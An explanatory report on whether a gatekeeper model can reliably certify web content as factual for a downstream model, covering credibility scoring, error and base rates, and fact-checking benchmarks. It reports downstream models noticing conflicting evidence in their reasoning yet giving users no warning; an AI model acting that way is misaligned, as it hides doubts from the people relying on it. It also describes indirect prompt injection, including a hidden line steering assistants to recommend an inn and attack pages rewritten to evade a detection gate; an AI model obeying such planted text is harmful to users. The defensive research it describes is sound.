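# Whether a gatekeeper model can reliably certify web content as factual before another model uses it

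## What would it mean to certify a web page as factual?

A gatekeeper model is an AI model that checks web content and issues a verdict on it before another model uses it. The verdict may be a pass, a rejection, a score, a label or a warning. The other model, called the downstream model, uses whatever gets through to answer a question or carry out a task. It is a large language model, a program that learned from large amounts of text to produce text in reply to an input. The gatekeeper is often one too, though a smaller classifier can do the job. People build such pairs because language models now read the open web while they work, and anyone can publish there.

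### How a model answers from web pages

A language model has no record of events after its training, and it sometimes produces fluent but false statements. The usual remedy for both problems is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches documents when a user asks a question and adds them to the model's input. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, splits the process into two stages. During retrieval, an encoder turns the question and every document into lists of numbers, a similarity function scores how close each document is to the question, and the system keeps the k closest. During generation, the model receives the question, those k documents and an instruction prompt, and writes the answer. The answer is y = F(q, R(q, D), P), where q is the question, D is the collection of documents, R is the retriever,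 P is the prompt and F is the model.

Nothing in that formula measures truth. A false page can score as high on similarity to the question as a true one. Downstream models also tend to follow what they receive. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) gave models a genuine but outdated document on questions they had answered correctly without one. With no instruction to trust the document, a Llama model switched to a wrong answer in 30% of cases and a Qwen model in 37%. When the prompt told them to follow it, the rates rose to 66% and 75%.

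An early proposal for checking pages beforehand, *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2024), labels each document as high, medium or low credibility before the model answers. Language models of the time, including ChatGPT, made little use of these labels, so the team fine-tuned models that did. A document's level is based on its relevance to the question, lowered if the document is old, and capped at the rating of its source. Because the claims themselves aren't checked, a recent, relevant article from a trusted newspaper gets the top level even if its main figure is wrong.

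Some systems already use the word "certified". In *Cordon-MAS* (2026), a defence against false documents planted by an attacker, the model that writes the answer receives only claims that an auditor model has approved, not the raw documents. Under a separate gating prompt, evidence that all comes from one document counts as insufficient. This is sensible, but two pages that copied the same mistake would meet the requirement. "Certified" here means that a model approved the claim, which doesn't guarantee that the claim is true.

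### Four things a verdict could assert

A gatekeeper that passes a page could be asserting any of these:

- The page's claims are true. A claim is a single statement that can be true or false, and its truth depends on the world, whatever anyone has written about it.
- Other texts support the claims. Support is a relation between a claim and a given text that backs it, so a claim can have plenty of support and still be false.
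- The source is credible: the site or author deserves trust in general, apart from any one claim.
- The page contains no hidden instructions, meaning text that addresses the AI model and tries to steer it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

An invented example shows how far apart these can be. Suppose a county library publishes the following page:

> Pellow Bridge opened in 1931. The mason Ellis Crane cut his initials under its north arch. Vehicles of up to 18 tonnes may cross. No bridge on the river is more handsome.

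The bridge opened in 1932, but two local history sites copied 1931 from the same misprinted newspaper. Crane's initials are there, and nobody else has written about them. The council lowered the weight limit to 7.5 tonnes last spring, and several older pages still give 18. Someone has also broken into the library's site and added a line in white text on a white background that tells AI assistants to recommend the Pellow Inn.

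| Sentence | True? | Do other texts support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Opened in 1931 | No | Yes |
| Crane's initials | Yes | No |
| 18 tonnes | Not since last spring | Yes, older ones |
| Handsomest bridge | Opinion | Does not apply |

A gatekeeper that rates sources passes this page because the library is usually careful. One that checks claims for support passes the wrong date and the wrong weight limit, and blocks the one true claim. A scan for hidden instructions rejects the page for a reason unrelated to the bridge. An anonymous blog with the right date, the right limit and no hidden instructions would reverse most of these results.

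Measurements show the same separations. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), which evaluates a small research agent, counts a claim as supported when a judge model assigns at least a 0.5 probability that the cited source entails it. An agent can therefore score well while citing the wrong sources, and the measure doesn't test whether its answers are accurate. An answer can also be correct while its citations fail to support it, as *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) notes.

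Whether a page supports the claim citing it is also a separate question from whether it is a suitable source. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, graded 761,495 citations in answers from ten models with web search. In 30.6% of them the citing sentence misrepresented its source, and 27.1% relied on an unsuitable type of source, such as a personal blog for a medical question. Another failure, citing a page whose purpose conflicted with the question, such as a promotional page for a factual query, occurred in 5.1%. All three failures occurred together in 0.42% of citations, as expected if they were unrelated. Across models, there was even a trade-off between choosing suitable sources and representing them accurately. GPT-5 picked unsuitable sources for only 8.0% of its citations but misrepresented 42.3%, while Claude Haiku picked unsuitable sources for 30.1% and misrepresented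 12.3%. A single judge model did all the grading, though it agreed well with human annotators on samples.

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) scored the credibility of sources and the truth of claims separately in four models' answers to 3,135 prompts about politics and the news. Claude Opus 4.7 cited the best sources on average (81.5 out of 100), but only 58.9% of its answers were free of false claims. GPT-5.5 scored 74.3 on sources, and 91.1% of its answers had no false claims. Four models are too few to establish a general relationship between the two scores, and these are AI answers rather than web pages, but the result is enough to rule out using one score as a substitute for the other. *WildSEEK* (2026), an evaluation of how models seek information, also measures the two separately, using a fact-checking program for claims and Media Bias/Fact Check ratings for sources.

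Hidden instructions need a separate test. *Decision Models as Retrieval Gates Against Injection and Pollution* (Ghadamyari and Habibi, 2026) describes a small gate model placed between a search engine and an answering model. The gate answers separate questions about whether a passage instructs an AI and whether it is filler or engineered to mislead. Neither question tests whether the passage is true, so an honest mistake can pass both.

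### Why a page is harder than a claim

Fact-checking research mostly deals with single claims, but a web page usually contains many, and small error rates add up. Suppose a page has 20 claims and a gatekeeper judges each correctly with probability 0.98, independently of the others. It judges all 20 correctly with probability 0.98^20, or about 67%. To reach 95% for the whole page, it would need to judge each claim correctly 99.74% of the time. Independence is a simplification. Clustered errors (one misread table might spoil five verdicts) would raise the chance of getting the whole page right, to at most 98%. The chance would be lowest, at 60%, if the gatekeeper never made more than one error per page.

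Someone also has to decide how verdicts on claims combine into a verdict on the page. Suppose the gatekeeper rejects any page on which it judges at least one claim false. With the same 98% accuracy and independent errors, it wrongly rejects 33% of pages whose 20 claims are all true, and passes a page with exactly one false claim only 1.4% of the time. If it instead allows one claim judged false per page, then at the same accuracy it wrongly rejects only 6% of the fully true pages, but passes a page with one false claim 69% of the time. *Cordon-MAS* avoids this problem by passing individual claims instead of pages, but this separates each claim from the text around it.

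Wilde and colleagues report figures for this build-up. GPT-5.5 averaged 13.9 checkable claims per answer, with 0.85% of them false, and 8.9% of its answers contained at least one false claim. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 17.0 claims, 4.30% and 41.1%. If errors were independent, those average rates would put at least one false claim in roughly 11% and 53% of answers, so false claims do seem to cluster somewhat, but not enough to greatly reduce the share of answers affected.

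Certification also requires deciding what counts as a claim and what counts as a false one. "No bridge on the river is handsomer" has no truth value that a gatekeeper could check, and many sentences fall between opinion and fact. Wilde and colleagues asked specialists with fact-checking experience to judge claims, and found agreement of 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Most disputes were about how strictly to apply the standard. For example, the claim that "most states" openly criticise the structure of the UN Security Council leaves unclear how many states count as "most" and how open the criticism must be. The raters were instructed to resolve ambiguity in the claim's favour and reserve "false" for clear contradictions. A stricter rule would be just as defensible and would produce different error rates for the same gatekeeper.

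A page can also mislead without a single false sentence. The library's page might leave out that Pellow Bridge is shut for repairs. *VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026), a fact-checking benchmark, scores missing context separately from truth, and a claim that is technically true but lacks crucial context still fails overall. Only 192 of its 12,453 failing claims fail on this ground, but that more likely reflects what fact-checkers choose to check than how serious a problem omission is.

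A true story can mislead readers by what it omits. According to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024), Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated how more than 13,000 Facebook posts affected people's intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine. Unflagged content that encouraged scepticism had 46 times the impact of misinformation flagged by fact-checkers. False posts were individually more persuasive, but far fewer people saw them. One of the most viewed links was a true newspaper story about a doctor who died shortly after vaccination. A gatekeeper that checked only whether each sentence was true would have passed that story. The study concerns human readers, however, and its effect sizes may not carry over to language models. Detecting an omission requires information from outside the page, so *Latent Causal Void* (2026), a method for detecting misinformation, tries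 to reconstruct the missing fact by comparing an article with its context.

An accurate page can also become outdated without changing, and so can a stored verdict about it. A page from 2023 that presents the Chevron doctrine, under which American courts deferred to federal agencies, as current law was accurate until the Supreme Court overruled the doctrine in 2024. Ahmed and colleagues tested whether models can account for such changes, using 50 cases in which official guidance had changed. They kept the old document fixed and varied only the date of the question, which made little difference to the answers. When the prompt also stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases, and the largest Llama model in 47 or 50, depending on the format. A gatekeeper would therefore need to attach the date on which a page's content stopped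 being valid, but a page written before the change usually cannot contain that date.

### False acceptance, false rejection and the base rate

A gatekeeper can fail by passing false content (false acceptance) or by blocking true content (false rejection). The damage from each kind of error depends on the base rate, which is the share of false items among all items checked.

Suppose a gatekeeper screens 10,000 pages, and count a page as false if it gets something wrong that matters for the question. The gatekeeper catches 90% of false pages and wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones. Here are the results for two base rates:

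| | 5% of pages false | 30% of pages false |
|---|---|---|
| False pages passed | 50 | 300 |
| Sound pages passed | 9,025 | 6,650 |
| Share of passed pages that are false | 0.55% | 4.3% |
| False pages rejected | 450 | 2,700 |
| Sound pages rejected | 475 | 350 |
| Share of rejections that are mistakes | 51% | 11% |

When 5% of pages are false, very few of the pages that reach the downstream model are false, but just over half of the rejections are mistakes. When 30% are false, most rejections are correct, but the share of passed pages that are false is almost eight times as high. In general, that share is bm / (bm + (1 − b)(1 − r)), where b is the base rate of false pages, m is the share of false pages that the gatekeeper misses and r is the share of sound pages that it rejects. A developer can measure m and r in advance on test pages, but b depends on where the gatekeeper is used.

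Plain accuracy mostly hides how well the gatekeeper tells true pages from false ones. If 5% of pages are false, the gatekeeper classifies 94.75% of all pages correctly, while a program that passed everything would classify 95% correctly. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on true pages and the accuracy on false pages, shows the difference, with 92.5% for the gatekeeper and 50% for the program that passes everything.

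The base rate of false claims varies widely by source. Rothermel and colleagues found that only about 0.3% of published fact-checks concern a claim that holds up, because fact-checkers seek out false ones. To get a balanced test, they had language models write corrected versions of failing claims. If the gatekeeper in the example screened the published fact-checks with the same error rates, about 97% of the claims it passed would be false. By contrast, the false-claim rates that Wilde and colleagues measured in AI answers were all below 5%. Neither figure is the base rate for pages that a search engine returns, which surely differs by topic, for example between bus timetables and miracle cures.

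The harm also depends on whether the downstream model makes the same mistakes as the gatekeeper. If both accept a false page, its false claims end up in the answer.

### What "reliably" has to specify

A claim that a gatekeeper is "95% reliable" means very little without an error rate. Preferably, it should include both how often the gatekeeper passes bad pages and how often it rejects good ones, because an operator can usually lower one rate by raising the other. Ghadamyari and Habibi planted pages containing instructions for the answering model, which followed them in 13.6% of cases even with standard clean-up measures in place. Their gate cut this to 5.7% but wrongly dropped 2.2% of harmless pages that contained instructions for human readers. A stricter threshold reduced successful attacks to 2.9% but increased wrongly dropped pages to 27.4%.

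An error rate depends on the pages used to measure it. The 2.2% is 4 out of 186 harmless pages, all built from eight templates, and another set of harmless pages could give quite a different rate.

An acceptable miss rate also depends on whether anyone is trying to deceive the gatekeeper. Missing 10% of ordinary errors is tolerable for many purposes, but an attacker can write many versions of the same falsehood. If each version had an independent 10% chance of passing, at least one of 20 would get through 88% of the time. An attacker who sees the gatekeeper's scores can use them to guide the rewriting. When Ghadamyari and Habibi let a language model rewrite 200 attack pages up to eight times with the gate's scores in view, every page ended up below even the stricter threshold. Few of the rewritten instructions still worked on the answering model, because text that no longer addresses an AI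 also tends to have less influence on one. Rewording a false statement to look respectable, however, leaves it false and probably makes it more convincing.

A gatekeeper is reliable if its rates of false acceptance and false rejection stay below stated limits for a given population of pages, kind of attacker (or none), and meaning of the verdict. The same gatekeeper can meet this standard for honest news articles but not for product reviews, or when its verdict means that a page's claims are supported but not when it means that they are true.

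## How are a gatekeeper and a downstream model connected?

The same error rates can cause very different amounts of harm, depending on when the gatekeeper checks a page and what the system does with the verdict. Wrongly rejecting a page does no harm if the system only labels it and four other pages contain the same fact, but it can prevent a correct answer if the system deletes the only page with that fact.

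### One page from search to answer

Suppose someone asks an assistant for the weight limit on Pellow Bridge. The downstream model writes a query, and the search engine returns five pages. The library's page and three older ones give 18 tonnes, while a council notice from last spring gives 7.5. The gatekeeper reads each page together with the question. It can compare a page with what it learned in training, with the other four pages, or with the results of its own searches. It then issues a verdict, perhaps a score from 0 to 10, and the system acts on it before the downstream model writes its answer.

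A document's credibility score depends on what it is compared with. *CrEst* (2025) estimates credibility from agreement, so it gives higher scores to documents that resemble the others retrieved. On the bridge question, this method could easily give the council's notice the lowest score of the five.

After the gatekeeper scores the pages, the system can delete those with low scores, keep them with a label in the prompt, or reduce the downstream model's attention to them. It can also limit the search to chosen sources beforehand. Deletion and labels work with any model, but changing attention requires access to the model's internals, which makers of closed models don't offer. *CrEst* therefore has one method for open models and another for models that can be accessed only through text.

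### When to check

The earliest opportunity is when a page enters the index, the stored collection that a search runs over. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, split documents in advance into triples of subject, predicate and object, and have a language model score each triple's credibility from 0 to 10. The model considers whether the subject and object exist, and then whether the stated relation between them holds. If a triple names Einstein as the first winner of the physics Nobel Prize, for example, both ends are real but the relation is false. When a question arrives, the system ranks triples by

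R = α × relevance + (1 − α) × credibility.

Scoring in advance adds no delay at question time. But in the weighted sum, high relevance can make up for low credibility. With α = 0.5 and both parts on a scale from 0 to 1, a false triple with relevance 0.9 and credibility 0.3 scores 0.60 and outranks a true one with relevance 0.5 and credibility 0.6, which scores 0.55. Stored scores also go out of date, and nobody can score the whole open web in advance. In their experiments, Jiang and colleagues scored only triples from the documents that came with each test question.

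Most gatekeepers check content at retrieval, when they have access to both the question and the competing pages. The user has to wait during each check, so an agent that searches ten times adds ten delays.

A third option is to check after the downstream model has drafted an answer. *VerifAI* (2026), a search engine for biomedical questions, writes answers that cite abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. It then uses natural language inference, a test of whether one text follows from another, to compare the answer's claims with the cited abstracts. This leaves much less text to check, but it tests whether the sources support the claims, not whether the claims are true, so an answer that gave 18 tonnes and cited the library's page would pass. It also isn't strictly gatekeeping, because the downstream model has already used the page, and the check may come too late for an agent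 that acts on what it reads.

A system can also check at several points. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with guard agents that check the user's request, the research plan, the retrieved sources and the finished report. The source guard flags malicious pages and rates every page from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, authority and timeliness. It doesn't remove any pages, so the model that writes the report receives all of them with their average ratings. Flagged pages get the minimum rating. None of the three ratings measures whether a page is true, and averaging can hide a low score. A page rated 5 for helpfulness and timeliness but 1 for authority still gets 3.7. Adding the source guard to the request and plan guards raised the rate of successful defence only from 48.4% to 50.1%. The source guard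 detected malicious sources in 11% to 35% of cases, depending on the model.

### Separate gatekeepers and models that check their own sources

Huang and colleagues used separate agents as guards. The auditor in *Cordon-MAS* and the small gate that Ghadamyari and Habibi placed behind a search engine are also separate agents. Separate agents can still use the same model. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues used o4-mini as both the guard and the model doing the research.

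Other systems leave the checking to the model that answers. Self-RAG, for example, generates special markers to judge whether a search is necessary and whether the output is relevant, according to Jiang and colleagues. TrustRAG, a defence against planted documents, discards documents that conflict with the model's internal knowledge.

Without such machinery, models are poor at checking their own sources. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models a web search tool and 418 factual questions, and rewrote the search results to contain a plausible wrong answer, such as a former chancellor in place of the current one. When the false value appeared in the results, the models used it in their final answers 68.0% of the time on average. They did so 56.4% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without searching. On a smaller set of questions,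 GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted the false value about half the time.

A downstream model can detect a conflict and still use the false value without warning the user. In runs where Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite adopted the false value, 62.8% of the available summaries of its reasoning mentioned a conflict, but none of the corresponding answers included a warning. This is probably the best argument for a separate gatekeeper, because ordinary software can enforce the gatekeeper's verdict whether or not the downstream model acts on a conflict it detects.

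Instructions helped a little. Across six models, telling the models to verify conflicting results with further searches reduced adoption from 75.4% to 70.0%. Telling them to compare results with their own knowledge reduced it to 67.6%, but also lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 90.9% when the search results were correct.

### Restricting the search

Search engines accept operators that narrow a query, such as "site:" for a domain and "after:" for a date. Models rarely use them even when instructed to. In *Careful Queries, Credible Results*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to use them by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many responses and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. They call the system WebFilter.

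During training, WebFilter gets a reward of −1 for a badly formatted response. Otherwise the reward is 0.4z + 0.2c + 0.4F, where z is 1 if a larger judge model accepts the answer, c is 1 if the judge finds that the operators improved the search, and F measures word overlap with the reference answer. If that sum is zero but the model used an operator, the reward is 0.1, which encourages experimentation early in training. The judge is used only during training. After that, WebFilter is a single model that chooses its own sources, and no second model checks the pages it retrieves.

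With the reward for using operators, the share of queries containing them rose from less than 10% to more than 75%. The gains in accuracy were smaller. On six question sets, WebFilter beat DeepResearcher, an earlier system built on the same Qwen model, by 0.4 to 1.5 percentage points as graded by a language model. Adding the two new rewards to the same setup raised accuracy from 65.8% to 74.3% on Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that depend heavily on web search, but lowered it from 63.6% to 63.1% on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. The tests used live Google results with no planted false pages, so they can't separate the benefit of avoiding falsehoods from that of avoiding irrelevant pages.

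Restricting a search to trusted sources fails when those sources don't contain the answer. In one example, WebFilter was asked which product was advertised as cleaning a big carpet for less than half a crown. It first searched only Wikipedia and found nothing relevant, then dropped the restriction and found the answer, "1001", in a post. This was sensible, but it means that the system relies on the open web for the questions its preferred sources don't cover.

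### Training the downstream model to read labels

In 2024, Pan and colleagues presented an early example of labelling pages for credibility without removing any. To teach models to use the labels, the team built about 15,000 training examples from existing question sets. A retriever labelled documents and sentences by relevance alone. The team then gave GPT-3.5 the question, the labelled documents and the correct answer, and had it write an explanation that referred to the labels. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models to produce these explanations.

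The most relevant test used 480 multiple-choice questions from news quizzes, with real articles and fake ones written by language models. When three quarters of the articles were fake, Llama 2 7B answered 21.3% of questions correctly with labels in its prompt, and 44.2% after fine-tuning. Mistral 7B answered 31.5% and 61.3%. Training helped both models use the labels, but the team had made the fake articles and classed them as unreliable from the start, so no gatekeeper had to identify them.

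### Lowering the attention paid to doubtful pages

Fine-tuning takes data and computing power. *CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), short for Credibility-aware Attention Modification, instead adjusts attention heads in an existing model. These units, of which Llama 3 8B has 1,024, set how much weight each token (a word or part of one) places on the tokens before it. CrAM lowers the weights on doubtful documents in some of these heads.

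It first rescales the credibility scores of the retrieved documents:

s̄ᵢ = (sᵢ − min) / (max − min),

where min and max are the lowest and highest scores in the set. Tokens outside the documents, such as those of the question, get 1. In each chosen head, CrAM multiplies the weight on every token by the rescaled score of its document, and then scales the results so that they again sum to 1. Say a token places weight 0.5 on a false document, 0.3 on a true one and 0.2 on the question, and the rescaled scores are 0, 1 and 1. The new weights are 0, 0.6 and 0.4.

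To choose the heads, the team took 100 questions, each with several documents, one of them known to be false. For every question it measured P₀, the probability that the model gives the wrong answer the false document supports. It then blocked that document in a single head h and measured the probability again, as P₁. The head's effect is

IE(h) = P₀ − P₁.

A large positive value means that the head helps turn the false document into a wrong answer. CrAM averages these values over the 100 questions, ranks the heads and modifies those at the top. It uses another 100 questions to decide how many heads to modify. Most heads have an effect near zero. Selection matters, since modifying every head in Llama 3 8B cut its score on Natural Questions from 36.9% to 22.4%.

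The rescaling always gives the lowest-scored document a 0, however good its original score. If four sound pages get 10, 10, 10 and 9, the chosen heads give no attention to the fourth. The same would happen to the council's notice in the bridge example if the gatekeeper scored it slightly below the other documents.

### Perfect labels and labels from a model

Deng and colleagues tested CrAM in two ways. In the first, every true document got a score of 10 and every false one got a 1. In the second, GPT-3.5 assigned the scores, so only this version tests a gatekeeper. Each question came with four Wikipedia passages and one false, news-style text that GPT-3.5 also wrote.

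Jiang and colleagues later repeated the comparison on questions that require facts from several documents. The table shows the percentage of Llama 3 8B's answers that exactly match the reference, on one question set from each team. With perfect labels, removal leaves only the original documents, so those entries are the scores with no false documents.

| | TriviaQA, perfect labels | TriviaQA, model's labels | HotpotQA, perfect labels | HotpotQA, model's labels |
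|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 36.8 | 36.8 | 19.3 | 19.3 |
| Score in the prompt | 53.5 | 49.5 | 48.4 | 38.5 |
| Removal | 64.3 | 57.7 | 49.9 | 38.6 |
| CrAM | 64.4 | 62.2 | 50.8 | 33.4 |
| ReliableRAG | – | – | 53.4 | 40.3 |

With perfect labels, CrAM does about as well as removal, so any advantage of lowering attention should appear when labels are imperfect. The two teams disagree on whether it does. Deng and colleagues found that CrAM beat removal by 1.4 to 4.5 points in all six combinations of model and question set. Jiang and colleagues tried nine combinations, and removal beat CrAM in seven, tied in one and lost in one. The rescaling may explain this. Perfect labels give every true document full weight, but a model's scores vary, so CrAM partly suppresses many true documents that a removal threshold would have kept. That does more harm when an answer needs several of those documents.

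The drop in score when model-made labels replace perfect ones measures the harm done by the gatekeeper's mistakes. On HotpotQA, the drop was 17.4 points for CrAM and 13.1 for ReliableRAG (in the variant that worked better with model-made labels). With model-made labels, ReliableRAG led simple removal by only 1.7 points on HotpotQA, though by more on the two other question sets. Pan and colleagues saw a similar gap when they replaced their retriever's labels with correct ones, which raised their 7B model's average score on three question sets from 46.6% to 61.0%. Those labels concerned relevance rather than truth, but in both cases results with perfect labels are an upper limit that a real gatekeeper may fall well short of.

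### What removal costs

The harm from wrongly removing a page depends on how many other pages contain the needed fact. Suppose a gatekeeper wrongly rejects 5% of sound pages, independently of each other. If five pages each contain the answer, the gatekeeper is extremely unlikely to reject all five. If only one page contains it, the system loses the answer 5% of the time. If the answer requires four particular pages, the system loses at least one of them 19% of the time.

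Some defences remove far more than 5%. TrustRAG deletes suspiciously tight clusters of similar documents, as well as documents that contradict the model's own knowledge. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested it with no attack under way on NeoQA, a set of questions about invented news that a model can't answer from memory. TrustRAG removed 91.48% of the retrieved documents, and the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 29.13% to 5.79%. Accuracy also fell at thresholds other than TrustRAG's default.

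Invented news is a hard case for this defence, probably because articles about the same event resemble each other and nothing in the model's training could confirm them. Real breaking news also has both properties. Tests on older questions can miss the problem because a model without its documents may still answer correctly from its training.

Keeping doubtful pages with a label avoids such losses, but only if the downstream model uses the label well. In Pan and colleagues' results for models without special training, ChatGPT did better on six of seven question sets when low-credibility documents were labelled than when they were removed, while Mistral 7B did better on only two. Some other defences answer from each document separately and then take a vote, which avoids deciding in advance which page to drop.

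### What a wrong label does to the downstream model

If a gatekeeper passes a false page and marks it as verified, the downstream model might rely on the page more than it would have without any check.

The closest experiment is by Yang and colleagues, who attached reliability labels to falsified search results and told six models to consider the labels. Without the labels or the instruction, the models adopted the false value 75.4% of the time. The rate was 70.3% with the label "Low" and 74.9% with the wrong label, "High". Numeric labels worked no better, with rates of 71.5% for a reliability of 0.10 and 73.7% for 0.95.

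On average, then, the wrong label did no harm compared with having no label, but the effect varied by model. "High" raised adoption of the false value by 1.5 to 2.4 points in four models, and lowered it by 3.9 points in GPT-5.4 mini and 6.8 points in GPT-OSS-20B. The instruction to consider reliability may have lowered adoption in those two models whatever the label was. Comparing "High" with "Low" avoids this problem because the instruction was present in both cases. Every model adopted the false value more often under "High" than under "Low", by 4.6 points on average.

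That is a small effect. A wrong "High" does little extra damage because the models already trust most of what they find, and for the same reason a correct "Low" gives little protection. The experiment may understate what labels can do, because the false value appeared throughout the search results and a model that distrusted them had little except its memory to rely on. The team labelled only falsified results, so the harm from marking a true page "Low" remains unknown.

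Stronger wording than the experiment used would probably increase both the benefit of correct labels and the harm of incorrect ones, if the downstream model followed it. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) labels documents HIGH if their trust score is at least 0.7 and LOW if it is 0.3 or below. Its prompt tells the downstream model to "strongly prefer" HIGH documents and to ignore or discount LOW ones as possible deliberate misinformation.

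No published experiment appears to test how a downstream model responds to a wrong verdict when it is told that the verdict came from a separate checking model. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026), a study of Claude Opus 5, includes a run with an external check, but the check was reliable by design. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) uses prompts that attribute false statements to "verified documents". One of these prompts also credits the journal Nature, which would make it hard to isolate the effect of the word "verified".

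The risk is probably greater when a gatekeeper forwards its own summary or extract instead of the page. Yang and colleagues also had models answer questions about long documents using another model's reading report. When the report contained a false claim, the answering models adopted it 94.7% of the time. *Cordon-MAS* may carry a similar risk, since its answering model can't go back to the documents.

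## How accurately do models verify claims?

On the standard test of whether a given document supports a claim, the best systems of late 2026 have a balanced accuracy of about 80%. A leading system that has to find the evidence itself reaches about 77% accuracy on a widely used set of real-world claims, where answering "refuted" every time would score 61%. Neither figure directly measures how well a gatekeeper would judge web pages, because some of the counted errors are mistakes in the test's answer key and some of the correct answers probably come from the model's memory of old news.

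### From a page to a verdict

Fact-checking programs usually work in five steps:

1. Split the text into separate claims.
2. Choose the claims worth checking.
3. Search for evidence about each one.
4. Judge whether the evidence supports or refutes the claim.
5. Combine the judgments into a verdict.

*The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*, a fact-checking competition, treats the middle three of the five steps as the core of the process, but any step can go wrong.

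AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims, includes one that the US congressman Morgan Griffith made in November 2020: "The USA has succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years." *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) prints it with the evidence that annotators found.

Splitting looks easy here only because the annotators had already rewritten the claim to stand alone. On a web page it might have read "We've succeeded in reducing them", which is useless as a search query. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) had a language model screen statements from 14 fact-checking datasets without showing it the accompanying documents. They discarded about 42% of the examples because statements such as "This is not considered overpopulation" were ambiguous or impossible to verify on their own.

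The next step is to choose which claims to check. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (Chen, He and Li, 2026) describes check-worthy claims as those that attract public interest and can influence how people behave. A country's emissions record qualifies, but the weight limit on Pellow Bridge probably doesn't. A gatekeeper instead needs to choose claims based on whether the downstream model is going to use them.

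To find evidence, the annotators turned Griffith's claim into three questions. The answers showed that gross US emissions were 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 and 6,472 million in 2017, and that carbon dioxide emissions rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018 after three years of decline. A system that stopped after the first two answers would miss the rise. The choice of questions greatly affects what evidence a search finds. On 20 AVeriTeC claims, searching for the claim's own words found complete evidence for only six, compared with nine for questions written by a model and 16 for questions written by annotators.

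Judging the evidence takes some reasoning. The first two figures imply a 12% fall, but the model has to do the subtraction. Models sometimes skip such steps, or reason correctly and then report the wrong conclusion. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) traced 293 claims through a fact-checking program built on a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The program found a sentence stating that the holiday honours exactly those contributions, and the model concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted. It then entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage backed that verdict, a safety rule changed it to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

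The last step is to combine the results. Griffith's claim has two answers in its favour and one against, and the annotators labelled it "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". A gatekeeper that can only pass or reject claims has to choose one of the two despite the conflict. Rules meant to prevent unfounded verdicts can also block sound ones at this stage. In the program that Pavlíček and colleagues studied, one rule triggered an extra check whenever a claim contained a verb of reporting, such as "said" or "declared". The rule was applied to the claim that 35% of revenue in Nigeria "goes to states" because the program misread "states" as a verb. On the claims from AVeriTeC and two other datasets, the rule overturned ten verdicts, seven of which had been correct.

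### Judging support from a given document

Some benchmarks give the model a document and a claim, so it only has to judge whether the document supports the claim, without searching for evidence. The main one is LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 human-labelled datasets. Its test set has 29,320 claims, each labelled supported or not supported. The overall score is the average of the balanced accuracies on the 11 datasets.

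*HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the task. A report states that Apple shares hit a record after strong international sales. The report supports the claim that the shares hit a record and contradicts the claim that they fell sharply. It neither supports nor contradicts a third claim, that demand for the iPhone X in emerging markets drove the rise. The second and third claims both count as unsupported, though the third may well be true.

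*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports the highest average so far, 79.51. Its system breaks a claim into parts and, for each part, asks three models from different providers a question with a fixed set of answers. Two of the models, called Readers A and B, are commercial "decision models", which return probabilities instead of text. The third, Reader C, is a general-purpose frontier model.

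The system starts from even odds that the claim is supported, and each answer multiplies those odds by a number that reflects its weight. For example, if two answers each tripled the odds, the odds would go from 1:1 to 9:1, a probability of 90%. The real multipliers are secret. A cap limits how far any single answer can move the result, and answers that rest on the same evidence count only once. An answer against the claim counts only if a second reader agrees. The system consults Reader C unless A and B are both confident that the document supports the claim.

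That confident agreement occurred on 5,911 claims, and the verdict was right on 98.7% of them. A gatekeeper that passed only these claims would have let through about 1% of the unsupported claims in the test set, but only about 26% of the supported ones.

GauntletScore's overall score is level with that of the best single checker, nimble-v4-max, at 79.45. The 95% interval around GauntletScore's result is 78.47 to 80.53. It also isn't clear that combining readers beats using the best one alone. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the full system scored 80.00 and Reader C alone scored 79.63, a difference that chance could easily explain.

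Both authors founded and own shares in Genstrata, the company that sells GauntletScore, and they keep the code, prompts and readers' identities secret, so nobody else can rerun the system. However, they froze it before the test and released its verdict on every claim, so anyone can recompute the score.

### What the score means per 100 claims

A gatekeeper with this balanced accuracy, 79.51%, would make about 41 errors when checking 100 true claims and 100 false ones. That figure doesn't show how many errors are true claims rejected and how many are false claims accepted. Hobbs and Hinson also report a separate rate for each kind of claim, and the table converts these rates into errors. The table treats "supported" as true and "unsupported" as false, which is right only if the documents are accurate and complete. The top row gives each of the 11 datasets equal weight.

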